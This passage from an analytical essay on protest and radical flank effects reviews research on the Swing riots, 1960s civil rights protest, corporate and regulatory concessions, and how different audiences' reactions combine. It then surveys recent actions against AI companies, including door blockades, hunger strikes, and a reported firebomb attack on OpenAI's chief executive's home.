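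The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its vote in 1830, before most of the riots happened. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away also made no clear difference to the vote in 1831. Voters seem to have reacted to burning haystacks they could see, or whose owners they knew, and not to reports from another county.

#### Who conceded, and to whom?

In this case, voters and the landowners who controlled some of the seats gave way. They were a small, privileged group, so they resemble a policymaking elite more than a modern general public. They gave nothing to the rioting farm laborers, who had no vote before or after the 1832 act. The act raised the electorate only from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%.

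Aidt and Franck think voters feared that discontented members of the middle and upper classes might ally with the rioters and use them to start a revolution, as had just happened in France. A limited reform would satisfy these potential leaders and leave the laborers on their own. In the inequality, the concession lowered p1 by winning over the people who could have turned the riots into a revolution, and c was small because the new voters also owned or rented valuable property.

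At the same time, the Whigs sent troops against the laborers, with the Tories' tacit support. Aidt and Franck checked whether voters were rewarding the Whigs for restoring order. Reformers did better in counties where courts sentenced rioters more harshly, but worse where the government set up special commissions to try them quickly. Neither pattern weakened the link between nearby riots and votes for reform.

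#### Members of Parliament reacted differently

A month before the 1831 election, the House of Commons passed the Reform Bill's second reading by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, studied how each English member voted. Rural riots in a member's area had no effect. Violent unrest in cities had some effect, but petitions and peaceful public meetings about reform had more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if they stood to gain from it, for example because their county would get more seats.

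The same riots therefore influenced voters but not the members who represented them. One possible reason is that most members did not live in their constituencies, especially the small rural ones, and many had a home in London, so they may have been more exposed to urban unrest than to the rural riots.

The prime minister, Charles Grey, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he wanted reform in order "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Grey had supported parliamentary reform for decades and fear of revolution was a good argument to use on lords who cared little for reform itself.

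Investors also seem to have believed that a deal would reduce the danger. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, in a study described by Aidt and Franck, found that the yield on British government bonds, which rises when investors see more risk, rose before the act and fell immediately after it passed. This is unusually direct evidence that people at the time thought p1 was lower than p0. But investors might have been relieved by any end to two years of uncertainty, including a final defeat of the bill.

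### A company with two activists to deal with

A company can make a deal faster than a parliament can, and can choose whom to make it with. When the Rainforest Action Network organized protests and a boycott against the office supplier Staples over deforestation in Indonesia, Staples chose to work with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) gives this as an example of a positive radical flank effect. The inequality would also predict this if working with the moderates made the company look responsible and giving in to the boycott made it look weak.

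Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, formally model this situation. A confrontational activist can run a campaign that harms a company, while a cooperative activist offers to work with it. If the company reaches an agreement with the cooperative activist, it avoids becoming a target. The more harm the campaign would do, the more the company should be willing to offer the cooperative activist, even though that activist has made no threat.

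In an online experiment based on the model, offers to the cooperative activist did rise with the harm that the confrontational one could cause. Economists call this kind of benefit to someone else a positive externality. Donors in the experiment recognized it and moved resources from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one. They moved more when the activists cared about their combined results rather than only their own.

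The donors Haines studied did the opposite after 1965. The simplest explanation is that the two groups wanted different things. Donors in the experiment were paying for concessions from a company, so it made sense to fund the threat that produced them. A foundation or corporation in the late 1960s may have wanted calm as much as civil rights. A movement that expects its radicals to bring in money for its moderates should therefore consider whether its donors fear the threat or welcome it.

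The experiment also compared a company that only maximizes profit with one that regulates itself by voluntarily doing some of what activists want. Both activists favored the self-regulating company, and the confrontational activist threatened it with a less aggressive campaign. Self-regulation thus reduced the pressure on the company to do more, and it offered less than the profit-maximizing company did.

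The experiment is good evidence that people can follow the bargaining logic when someone explains it. It is weaker evidence of how real executives would behave, because they have to guess how much harm a campaign will do and whether a deal with one group will satisfy another. They may also refuse out of anger, or because they expect a concession to encourage more campaigns.

### Regulators and hydropower licenses

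Grandy and Hiatt tested the radical flank effect on American regulators, using data on 778 applications to license hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issues these licenses, but each state can add conditions to a license, or delay it by refusing to certify that the plant meets water quality standards. Environmental, fishing and hunting groups often oppose the plants because dams and turbines can kill fish and damage rivers.

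Regulators approved 88% of the applications. Only 5% were rejected or withdrawn, and the other 7% were still pending in 2019. Grandy and Hiatt therefore studied how long approval took, which was 1,695 days on average. A delay of several years can be very expensive for a company.

The study counted newspaper reports of protests as radical tactics, and environmentalists' formal objections to an application as moderate ones. An application had a radical flank if it attracted both, and about 12% did at some point. This definition of a radical flank is much milder than in most research. Some protesters demanded that regulators remove dams completely, but their tactics were far milder than burning a farmhouse.

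Across all applications, the combination of protests and objections had no clear effect on how long a license took. Grandy and Hiatt expected that this average combined two opposite effects, depending on how much discretion regulators had, meaning how free they were to interpret and apply the law. They measured discretion with an index of state laws that protect private property by restricting environmental regulators, with more laws meaning less discretion.

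| Regulators' discretion | Applications | Effect of protests and objections together |
|---|---|---|
| High | 592 | Approval took 90% longer (about 1,526 days) |
| Low | 187 | Approval took 33% less time (about 560 days) |

Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who gets blamed. A regulator with a lot of discretion is responsible for the decision, so a protest can damage its reputation for competence and independence. This damage is d in the terms used above. Formal objections alone are easy to ignore, but when there is also a protest, the regulator has a reason to meet the objectors' more modest demands, because doing so is often enough to discourage further protests.

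A regulator with little discretion can instead say that the legislature is responsible. Legislators have less to fear from a small group of activists, and can use the protests to portray the whole movement as extreme, which reduces the moderates' influence. Formal objections did slow licensing in low-discretion states, where the law required regulators to consider them, but did not clearly slow it in high-discretion states.

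Grandy and Hiatt got similar results when they measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved in licensing, which ranged from one to seven. Protests and objections together slowed approval where few agencies shared the decision, and sped it up where many did. That supports their explanation, since an official can easily blame another agency when many are involved.

#### How much weight can the result bear?

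The evidence for a delay in high-discretion states is more convincing than the evidence that radicals backfired in low-discretion states. If about 12% of the low-discretion applications also drew both protests and objections, the backfire claim depends on only about 22 plants.

Activists also choose which plants to protest against. They probably pick the most harmful ones, which careful regulators would take longer to approve anyway. This could explain a delay under high discretion even if regulators didn't fear protest, but it could not easily explain faster approval under low discretion.

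States that pass many property rights laws may also differ in other ways. For example, their officials may be more hostile to environmentalists and might approve a license faster after a protest regardless of how much discretion they have. Grandy and Hiatt adjusted for the party in power and for how a state's members of Congress voted on environmental issues. They also ran a test that removed permanent differences between states in how quickly they approve licenses. That test does not rule out that officials in different states react differently to protesters for reasons other than discretion.

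Nobody asked the regulators what they feared either, so we don't know why they delayed the plants. They may have wanted to avoid more protests, or a protest may have led them to read the objections properly and order another study of the fish. A delay is also only a partial concession, since regulators eventually approved most of the plants. Still, this is some of the best evidence on unelected officials, and it suggests that the threat of embarrassment, as well as physical disruption, can lead them to concede.

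Companies can weaken the threat by giving moderates some of what they want before a protest could make doing so more expensive. In an exploratory analysis, Grandy and Hiatt found that activists were less able to delay a plant when the company had already addressed the concerns of regulators and moderate groups.

### Other reasons for giving way

Decision makers can also concede because protesters persuade them. Persuasion is hard to distinguish from fear when the protesters are sympathetic and would benefit from their own demands. Members of Congress who voted for the Civil Rights Act may have feared more unrest, been ashamed of segregation, or both. The Swing riots are more informative because reform gave the rioters nothing. Sympathy for hungry laborers gave voters little reason to support extending the vote to shopkeepers and wealthy tenants. Fear better explains why voters supported reform,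 especially since they reacted only to nearby riots.

Persuasion may explain more of what happened in the House of Commons, where petitions and peaceful meetings had more influence. But a petition can also carry a threat. When thousands of people in one town sign, their member learns that many people care about reform, and he may infer what they will do if he votes against it.

Fear of escalation can bring forward a concession that one party already wants and has drafted, as it did with parliamentary reform in 1832. Whig leaders had long supported reform, and in February 1830, six months before the first riot, the House of Commons voted down a proposal to give seats to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester. Aidt and Franck conclude that Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832. When c is that low for the people making the decision, even a moderate threat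 can be enough.

People also mostly remember cases in which reform followed protest. Anyone who studies only these will overestimate how often threats work, because failed uprisings attract less attention and the authorities may have crushed them early. Aidt, Leon and colleagues address this problem in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* by looking beyond Britain. They report that credible threats of revolution systematically led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Grandy and Hiatt avoid the problem by including every hydropower application, whether or not anyone protested.

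Britain also had many riots that led to nothing. Aidt and Franck found no evidence that food and labor riots before any of the seven elections between 1802 and 1826 helped the Whigs. Those riots may have been too small or too scattered to frighten anyone, but voters in those elections also had no reform bill to support. In 1831, frightened voters could choose a party with a specific, limited proposal that the rioters had done nothing to prepare and that had a realistic chance of passing.

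## How does one audience's reaction change the others'?

The Swing riots helped the cause of reform by frightening voters rather than by swaying sitting members of Parliament. A protest can therefore influence one audience through its effect on another.

One audience's reaction can change another's in three main ways. When a protest provokes a public backlash, voters can punish the politicians they associate with the protesters. Sympathizers whom a protest has mobilized can give moderates money, members and votes, which the moderates use to press officials. Politicians' words and police tactics affect what the public thinks of a protest it did not see.

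### From protest to news to votes

The best-known evidence on elections comes from *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020), a study of Black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. "Agenda seeding" is Wasow's term for using disruption to get an issue into the news. He argues that protesters' tactics influence whether reporters cover a protest and how they describe it, and that this coverage then affects what voters and politicians worry about.

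Wasow combined two sets of protest records. One comes from the *New York Times* index and covers both peaceful and violent protests. The other covers only protests with at least 30 participants that caused injury or property damage. He calls a protest nonviolent if the protesters did not start any violence, even if the police attacked them.

He treated a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. Local media might cover protests within roughly that distance. He looked at how the county's Democratic vote changed across the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. The Democrats had by then become the party of civil rights, so he used their vote as a stand-in for support for Black Americans' interests. He limited some of the analysis to counties that were at least 90% white, where the overall result is close to the white vote.

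Nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share in these counties by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the records and statistical model used.

Newspapers probably linked the protests to voters, since few voters saw one in person. Wasow picked 500 protests at random and collected 3,213 newspaper articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. Even neutral words appeared in different contexts. When an article on a nonviolent protest mentioned a store, the store was often the target of a boycott or sit-in. The word "riot" appeared in 77% of the articles on violent protests that mentioned a store.

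Ratner's *The Power of Protest* reports that a protest at which both police and protesters were violent received almost three times as much *New York Times* coverage as one at which neither was, but that coverage was about disorder. When only the police were violent, reporters still wrote mostly about rights. Civil rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma for their campaigns partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers on camera.

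Public concern followed a similar pattern. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, and by mid-1963, 48% did. Concern about "social control", a category that included crime and riots, reached 41% in August 1967, after several summers of urban unrest. A protest leader who counted only headlines would have considered both periods successful and missed the change in what concerned the public.

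### Rain in April 1968

A weakness of the county comparison is that riots may have been more likely in places where white voters were already leaving the Democrats. Wasow tried to address this by using rainfall data.

After Martin Luther King was assassinated on April 4, 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the country. People are less likely to gather outside when it rains, and rain falls regardless of local politics. Wasow used rainfall in the week after the assassination to predict which counties would be near a violent protest, then tested whether counties with a higher predicted chance voted differently in November. This technique, called an instrumental variable, requires that the April rain affected the November vote only through the protests.

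| Comparison | Change in Democratic share near violent protest |
|---|---|
| April 1968 protests, with statistical controls | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| April 1968 protests, as predicted by rain that week | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

As a check, Wasow repeated the test with rainfall from before King's death and from April 11 to 30, when only about 5% of the month's violent protests took place. Rainfall in neither period predicted the vote.

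Other researchers distrust the method in general. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviews 289 studies and lists 194 ways weather could affect an outcome besides the one a researcher has in mind. According to a summary by Poliscidata, plausible side effects are often large enough to overturn published results.

Neighboring counties also share the same weather, so they aren't independent data points. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman made this objection to an earlier study, which had used rain on the day of rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. He argued that the study's 2,758 data points were really more like five or ten. *Spurious Weather Effects* used simulations to show that when both rainfall and the outcome follow regional trends, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect up to 99% of the time.

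Wasow's checks address part of this objection, but they cover only two other periods of weather. The rain-based estimates are also three to five times as large as those from the ordinary comparison, which is a reason to doubt their size. The direction of the effect is more believable, because the ordinary comparisons and the analysis of all three elections also show Democrats losing votes near violent protests.

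#### Did the riots elect Nixon?

The Republican Richard Nixon narrowly beat the Democrat Hubert Humphrey in November 1968, with the segregationist George Wallace running as a third candidate. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times, assuming that King had lived and the 137 violent protests had not happened. In each run he gave Humphrey about 2 extra percentage points in the counties near a violent protest, a figure much closer to the ordinary estimates than to those based on rain.

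Humphrey won 75% of the simulations. In the most common outcome, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio, which brought his total to 275 electoral votes, above the 270 he needed to win.

The 75% figure assumes that the riots lost Humphrey votes, so it is not the probability that they lost him the election. The simulation varies only the number of votes lost, within a narrow range. It also assumes that all of Humphrey's extra votes come from Nixon. If some of the voters he lost went to Wallace instead, winning each of them back would have narrowed Nixon's lead by one vote rather than two. This assumption matters a lot because Humphrey is five electoral votes from defeat in the most common outcome. Violent protest could have tipped the election, but the simulation cannot show that it did.

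#### Do the results apply today?

Ryan Enos, who led the study of the Los Angeles riot, warns in an article by Blei against applying Wasow's results directly to the present. In the period Wasow studied, racial tension was close to its twentieth-century peak, and the destruction was far greater than in recent protests. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How Protest Movements Can Shape an Election*, Wasow said that news coverage in 2020 had mostly been about rights and justice, unlike coverage in the late 1960s.

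Recent evidence gives some support to both the main finding and the warning. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, found that most of the American protest movements they studied generated a lot of internet activity but had little other effect. The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 were an exception and increased support for the Democrats, although some of them involved violence. In general, protests did not cause a political backlash unless they became violent. Most protests may therefore have very little influence on policymakers through elections, whether positive or negative.

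### Votes in the House of Representatives

Wasow measured what voters did, while the economist Gábor Nyéki studied whether members of Congress changed their votes after protests in the same period. Using protest records from the *New York Times*, he compared how members from the same district voted before and after protests there.

*Does Hate Drive Out Hate?* (Nyéki, 2018), an early version of the research publicized by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported that peaceful protests made legislators vote more liberally on civil rights, while violent protests made them vote more conservatively. His dissertation, *Essays in Political Economy and Development Economics* (Nyeki, 2019), reached the same conclusion. But a later presentation, *Does Nonviolence Work?* (Nyéki, 2020), no longer found that violence clearly backfired. Peaceful protest still moved votes to the left on both civil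 rights and welfare bills, but violent protest had no effect apart from possible harm on crime bills.

The benefit of peaceful protest is therefore the more reliable half of the original finding. The presentation also estimated how large each bill's winning margin would have been without the protests:

| Bill | Actual margin | Without peaceful protests | Without violent protests |
|---|---|---|---|
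| 1964 Civil Rights Act | 38.3 points | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| 1965 Voting Rights Act | 61.4 points | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| 1968 Civil Rights Act | 18.6 points | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| 1968 Gun Control Act | 9.0 points | 6.6 | 12.0 |

By Nyéki's estimates, all four bills would have passed the House without the protests. The protests may still have mattered, because his method relies on differences between districts. If the television pictures from Birmingham influenced every member equally, his estimates would not include that effect. The figures also hold only if the same bills would have come to a vote without the protests.

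Some of the change probably came from new members rather than from persuasion. In the 2018 version, districts that replaced their representative responded more strongly, and the presentation shows that sitting members were less likely to stay in office after peaceful protests. Whiter districts also responded more. Nyéki suggests this is because the protests gave white voters new information, while Black voters already knew about segregation.

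### A concession can come before the electoral cost

The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which banned discrimination in housing, became law on April 11, a week after King's assassination. Voters could not react at the polls until November. An opinion article in Black Agenda Report calls the law a direct response to the riots and criticizes people who cite Wasow's research as proof that rioting failed.

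How much the riots contributed is unclear from the dates. The Senate had passed the bill in March, before King's death. The assassination caused grief and shame as well as riots, and any of these could have swayed members of the House. But the order of events shows that a movement can win a law and still help its opponents win an election later the same year.

Whether the delay helps a movement depends on how easily the next government can undo the concession. The housing law stayed in force after Nixon won. A promise to spend money or enforce a rule strictly is easier to drop, which is another reason for protesters to prefer binding rules.

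Politicians can also react to voters' anger before an election. The 1968 housing law included an anti-riot provision that conservatives had supported. According to research that Wasow cites, Congress received a great many letters about crime that year, and even liberal Democrats felt they had to vote for the Safe Streets bill. By August, 81% of Americans agreed that law and order had broken down. Wasow suggests that violent protest may win social programs, as peaceful protest does, but with a much greater risk of lasting repressive laws.

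A distant election both helps and hurts protesters. It gives the public time to forget a blockade, much as concern about civil rights fell almost as quickly as it had risen in 1963. But it also gives opponents time to keep reminding people of it.

### What mobilized sympathizers can supply

Moderates need people and money to turn attention into a law. *Washington representative careers and the institutionalization of the civil rights movement* used sign-in sheets from meetings of the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights to identify 138 people who lobbied for the 1964 Civil Rights Act on behalf of organizations. Many already had long experience in Washington. While protesters in the South kept civil rights on the front page, these lobbyists tried to persuade members of Congress.

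The sign-in sheets cannot show whether protest raised money for this lobbying or made it more effective. But Haines's data show that outside income rose across the movement in the 1960s, so some sympathizers who saw the protests plausibly helped pay for such work. In this way, a protest can influence a legislator without changing his mind about the protesters, because he hears from a respected lobbyist whose organization is growing.

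The Tea Party study traces more of this route by comparing places where rain kept people away from the April 2009 rallies with places where it did not. *When do protests affect policy?* discusses how a rally can affect policy by drawing in activists who go on to do political work. A rally may therefore matter less for what politicians think that day than for what some participants do over the next year. Gelman's doubts about rain apply here too. Because the rallies were legal, the study shows how mobilization can reach elites but not whether a radical action would start that mobilization.

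Newly mobilized voters can also offset some of the backlash. After the 1992 Los Angeles riot, support for school funding rose in the area as many new voters registered. Wasow's analysis of mostly white counties would miss any similar increase among Black voters in 1968. The two results are also compatible because a voter could want more money for schools and still prefer a president who promised to be tough on rioters.

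This route can also work against a movement. A donor who dislikes a blockade may cancel a gift to a moderate group that had nothing to do with it. The group then has fewer staff to send to hearings, even if officials don't know about the canceled gift or care about the blockade.

### How police and politicians shape public opinion

Elites also influence the public. Police decide how many officers to send to a protest, what the officers wear, and whom to arrest, and people who see pictures of the protest may draw conclusions about the protesters.

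In *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests*, White, English and Eckhouse (2024) first examined how police responses varied across more than 1,000 Black Lives Matter protests from 2014 to 2017. Police were present at two-thirds of them, made arrests at 17%, and used crowd-control measures such as riot gear or tear gas at 14%. Police were more likely to respond forcefully when protesters blocked highways or gathered after dark. But the size, timing and tactics of a protest explained less than a third of the variation, so local police decisions probably account for much of it.

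The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,710 Americans in April 2022. Everyone saw a photograph of peaceful protesters and read a short news story about people marching to City Hall after a young man had died in police custody. Half also read a sentence about a large police deployment and saw a photograph of armed officers behind barricades, but the protesters' behavior was the same in both versions.

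| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Without police | Effect of adding police |
|---|---|---|
| The event was violent | 1.83 | +0.15 |
| The protesters had violent intentions | 1.63 | +0.21 |
| The protesters were out to cause trouble | 1.79 | +0.15 |

These changes are modest, and most people still thought the protest was peaceful. Support for the protesters did not clearly fall. White participants accounted for most of the effect, while Black participants' views of how violent the protesters were hardly changed. However, the experiment included only 331 Black participants, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

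Another experiment, *Protest policing normative alignment and riot gear* (2025), found little evidence among its 1,150 participants that riot gear affected public feeling toward the police or support for police reform. The two results can both be right, because this experiment measured views of the police rather than of the protesters. Together they suggest that a single picture of armed police can change how dangerous a protest looks but rarely changes people's political views.

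That seems to conflict with Birmingham, where the police's use of force helped the protesters. The difference is probably what the public could see. Film of officers attacking peaceful marchers shows who is doing the harm, but people who see a line of officers behind barricades have to guess why so many were needed, and some will assume that the crowd is dangerous.

#### Law and order

Politicians can directly tell the public what to make of a protest. In *Racial protest violence and backlash*, Grossmann described Donald Trump as using images of unrest in 2020 to try to repeat Nixon's law-and-order campaign. Many political scientists think public opinion mostly follows politicians. If so, the voters in Wasow's study may have been reacting more to politicians' speeches about riots than to the riots themselves.

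Wasow tested whether the amount of protest on one day helped predict the next day's headlines and speeches in Congress. It did, for both peaceful and violent protest. Headlines and speeches also helped predict other trends, which suggests that influence ran in both directions. But this kind of test shows only which change tended to come first, not whether one caused the other.

The Republican Barry Goldwater campaigned on law and order in 1964 and lost heavily. Nixon used much the same message four years later, after hundreds of violent protests, and won. This suggests that politicians need events to point to before such a message will work. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Vietnam War and Wallace's candidacy also separated the two elections.

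A radical action can give a movement's opponents material to use against it, but they still have to use it. In Barcelona, support for 15M fell in the days after the riots, rather than immediately, while politicians were taking sides. Moderates can use that time to explain the grievance or distance themselves from the violence before opponents define the whole movement by it.

### Adding up the audiences

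A simple sum shows why the same action can help or hurt a cause depending on who decides. Give each audience's reaction a score, positive if it helps the goal and negative if it hurts. Give each audience a weight for its influence over the decision, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

Net effect = Σ(weight × change)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the audiences. Suppose a blockade changes the public by −3, sympathizers by +6 and officials by +1. All of these numbers are invented.

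| Weights (public, sympathizers, officials) | Public | Sympathizers | Officials | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, but officials move −2 | −0.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 |

The weights in the top row might suit a referendum, where voters decide. The weights in the other rows might suit a technical standard that a few officials write, such as one for AI models. The public dislikes the blockade equally in every row, but the blockade hurts the cause in the referendum and, if officials react well, helps it with the standard.

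The bottom row shows that protesters can't assume public opinion is safe to ignore whenever officials decide. If officials have most of the influence, the result depends mainly on their reaction, and a modest change in that reaction reverses it. An activist therefore can't tell whether the blockade will help just from knowing that the public has little say.

#### Why the numbers depend on one another

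The sum treats the three reactions as separate, but officials often react partly to the public. Let *a* be the share of the public's reaction that officials adopt, perhaps because they fear losing votes or have a minister who does. Their own reaction is still +1, so their total change is 1 − 3*a*. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the net effect becomes

1.6 − 2.1*a*

If officials ignore the public, *a* is 0 and the net effect is +1.6. If they adopt half its reaction, the net effect is +0.55. If they adopt all of it, their change is −2 and the net effect is −0.5, as in the bottom row. The blockade's net effect becomes negative once *a* passes about 0.76. The public's direct weight is only 0.1 throughout, so an audience with a small formal role can still have a large indirect effect.

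Sympathizers can pull officials the other way. Suppose officials adopt all of the public's reaction, but a moderate group uses new donations to hire a good lobbyist, so officials also adopt a quarter of the sympathizers' reaction. The officials' change then rises by 1.5 to −0.5, and the net effect rises to +0.55. Fear of escalation could also make officials concede regardless of what the other audiences think. If officials respond by sending riot police or condemning the protesters on television, the public's reaction may fall below −3.

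A protest may also change the weights themselves. When few people follow an issue, officials can settle it without thinking much about voters. A blockade that leads the evening news may make many more people care about the issue, which gives the public more weight just when it is angriest with the protesters. With weights halfway between the two sets in the table, the original reactions give a net effect of −0.05, so the benefit disappears even though nobody has changed their opinion. An approaching election could also give the public more weight.

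Nobody has measured these quantities together for a real protest. Adding them would also require a common scale, and it is not obvious how to compare points in a poll with one official's willingness to change a rule. Wasow's estimates cover part of how protest affects the way the public votes, and Nyéki's cover the change in votes in Congress, but the two can't be added as separate effects. If voters near a protest elected a different representative, the new member's votes partly reflect those voters' reaction, so adding the two estimates would count that reaction twice.

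## What have radical actions against AI companies done so far?

Radical action against AI companies is recent and involves few people, so the evidence is a handful of cases rather than estimates like those for the 1960s. Since 2024, activists have chained a company's doors shut, fasted outside offices, and blocked an entrance on the day a company went public. Prosecutors have also charged a man with trying to kill the head of OpenAI.

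Radical actions against AI companies fall into three groups: lawful protest, civil disobedience (openly breaking a law without violence to make a point), and violence. Reporters have covered the reactions of sympathizers, companies and the courts much more fully than the public's reaction.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the history of two activist groups that come up repeatedly. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to halt development of the most dangerous AI systems. It now has chapters around the world and a separate American organization, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. PauseAI holds demonstrations and does not let members break the law. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name.

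Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore says she kicked them out. In 2024 they founded Stop AI. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described it in December 2025 as mostly a small group of people who had once shared a house in Oakland. Stop AI says it is committed to nonviolence, and it wants the government to shut down work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people.

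PauseAI's tactics place it in the moderate faction, although many people would find its demand radical. It could gain from the contrast effect, but the public may struggle to tell it apart from Stop AI, which has a similar name and was founded by former PauseAI members.

### Chained doors and a trial

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Stop AI members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. On February 22, 2025, they locked a steel chain through the front door handles and sat down in front. The offices were closed that Saturday, so the protesters can't have kept many people from working.

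OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

Three defendants, including both founders of Stop AI, readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. They wanted a trial to publicize their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury was asked about the threat of human extinction from AI. In November 2025, a member of their defense team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage at a theater.

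In June 2026 a jury convicted the third defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old who had taught computer science for more than 40 years. The four charges included trespassing and interfering with a business. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety to achieve their ends.

The verdict is poor evidence of what the public thinks about AI or the protest, because jurors had to decide whether Kaufmyn had broken the law. Even a juror who was very afraid of AI could have voted to convict.

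Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had attracted attention around the world and were the reason Altman received a subpoena. The second claim is true only in the sense that there would have been no trial without the blockades. The subpoena was not a concession by OpenAI, and Altman's lawyers tried to have it thrown out. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's questions.

A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, and he went to jail in December 2025 after allegedly returning. This did not deter him, and police arrested him at another company's door less than a year later.

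### Hunger strikes in September 2025

Some protesters have used hunger strikes, which can be extreme without being illegal. Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on September 1, 2025, according to RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026). He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what he saw as reckless work (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fasted for a week and Reichstadter for 30 days.

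In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi explained that he had been to a short PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. He thought activists had to come back every day and be annoying to put pressure on a company. This resembles the argument that disruption works because ignoring a protest hurts its target. But a person fasting on the sidewalk does not stop anyone from working, so the harm to the company is mostly bad publicity. Both companies have kept developing more powerful models.

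The strikes may have had more effect on sympathizers. A striker's sacrifice might inspire other people to take easier actions, such as joining a lawful march. In March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Reichstadter took part, and Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism.

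However, Trazzi and Reichstadter were committed activists before their hunger strikes, so their presence at the march shows that they stayed involved, not that the strikes recruited anyone. To find out whether the strikes recruited others, a researcher would have to ask the other marchers when and why they decided to get involved.

### A lockdown and a firebomb

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that authorities believed came from Kirchner. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest because he had missed a hearing about the door blockades. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member, and he announced that he had left the group. He was still missing in April 2026.

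On April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco but injured nobody. State prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and destroying property with explosives. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison.

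The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis, and the judge ordered an evaluation (Newsday, 2026). In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

#### What the violence cost other activists

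PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence after both incidents and distanced themselves from the man accused of the attack. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had no role in the group. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would.

Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that when she landed, she began getting questions about the attack instead, and that people were smearing her group by linking it to the suspect. This is direct evidence that the attack hurt a moderate group's press coverage and took up its time, which is a negative radical flank effect. It does not show whether any member of Congress treated Elmore differently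 because of the attack.

Commentators disagreed about how much to blame the wider movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of it, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Moderates could benefit from a contrast with violent radicals only if the public accepts a distinction like Lubrano's, and condemning violence afterward may not protect them much if the public accepts Weiss-Blatt's argument instead.

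Some Stop AI members worried about being associated with the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, saw the attack as a reason to do more nonviolent organizing, which would give people "something other than violence to do." If she is right, civil disobedience might reduce violence among desperate people. But Kirchner's case is a reason for caution, because he had helped found a group that offered a nonviolent alternative.

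Altman responded in a blog post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. He acknowledged the activists' concern without granting any of their demands. The federal prosecutor in San Francisco said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

### The blockade at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. More than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

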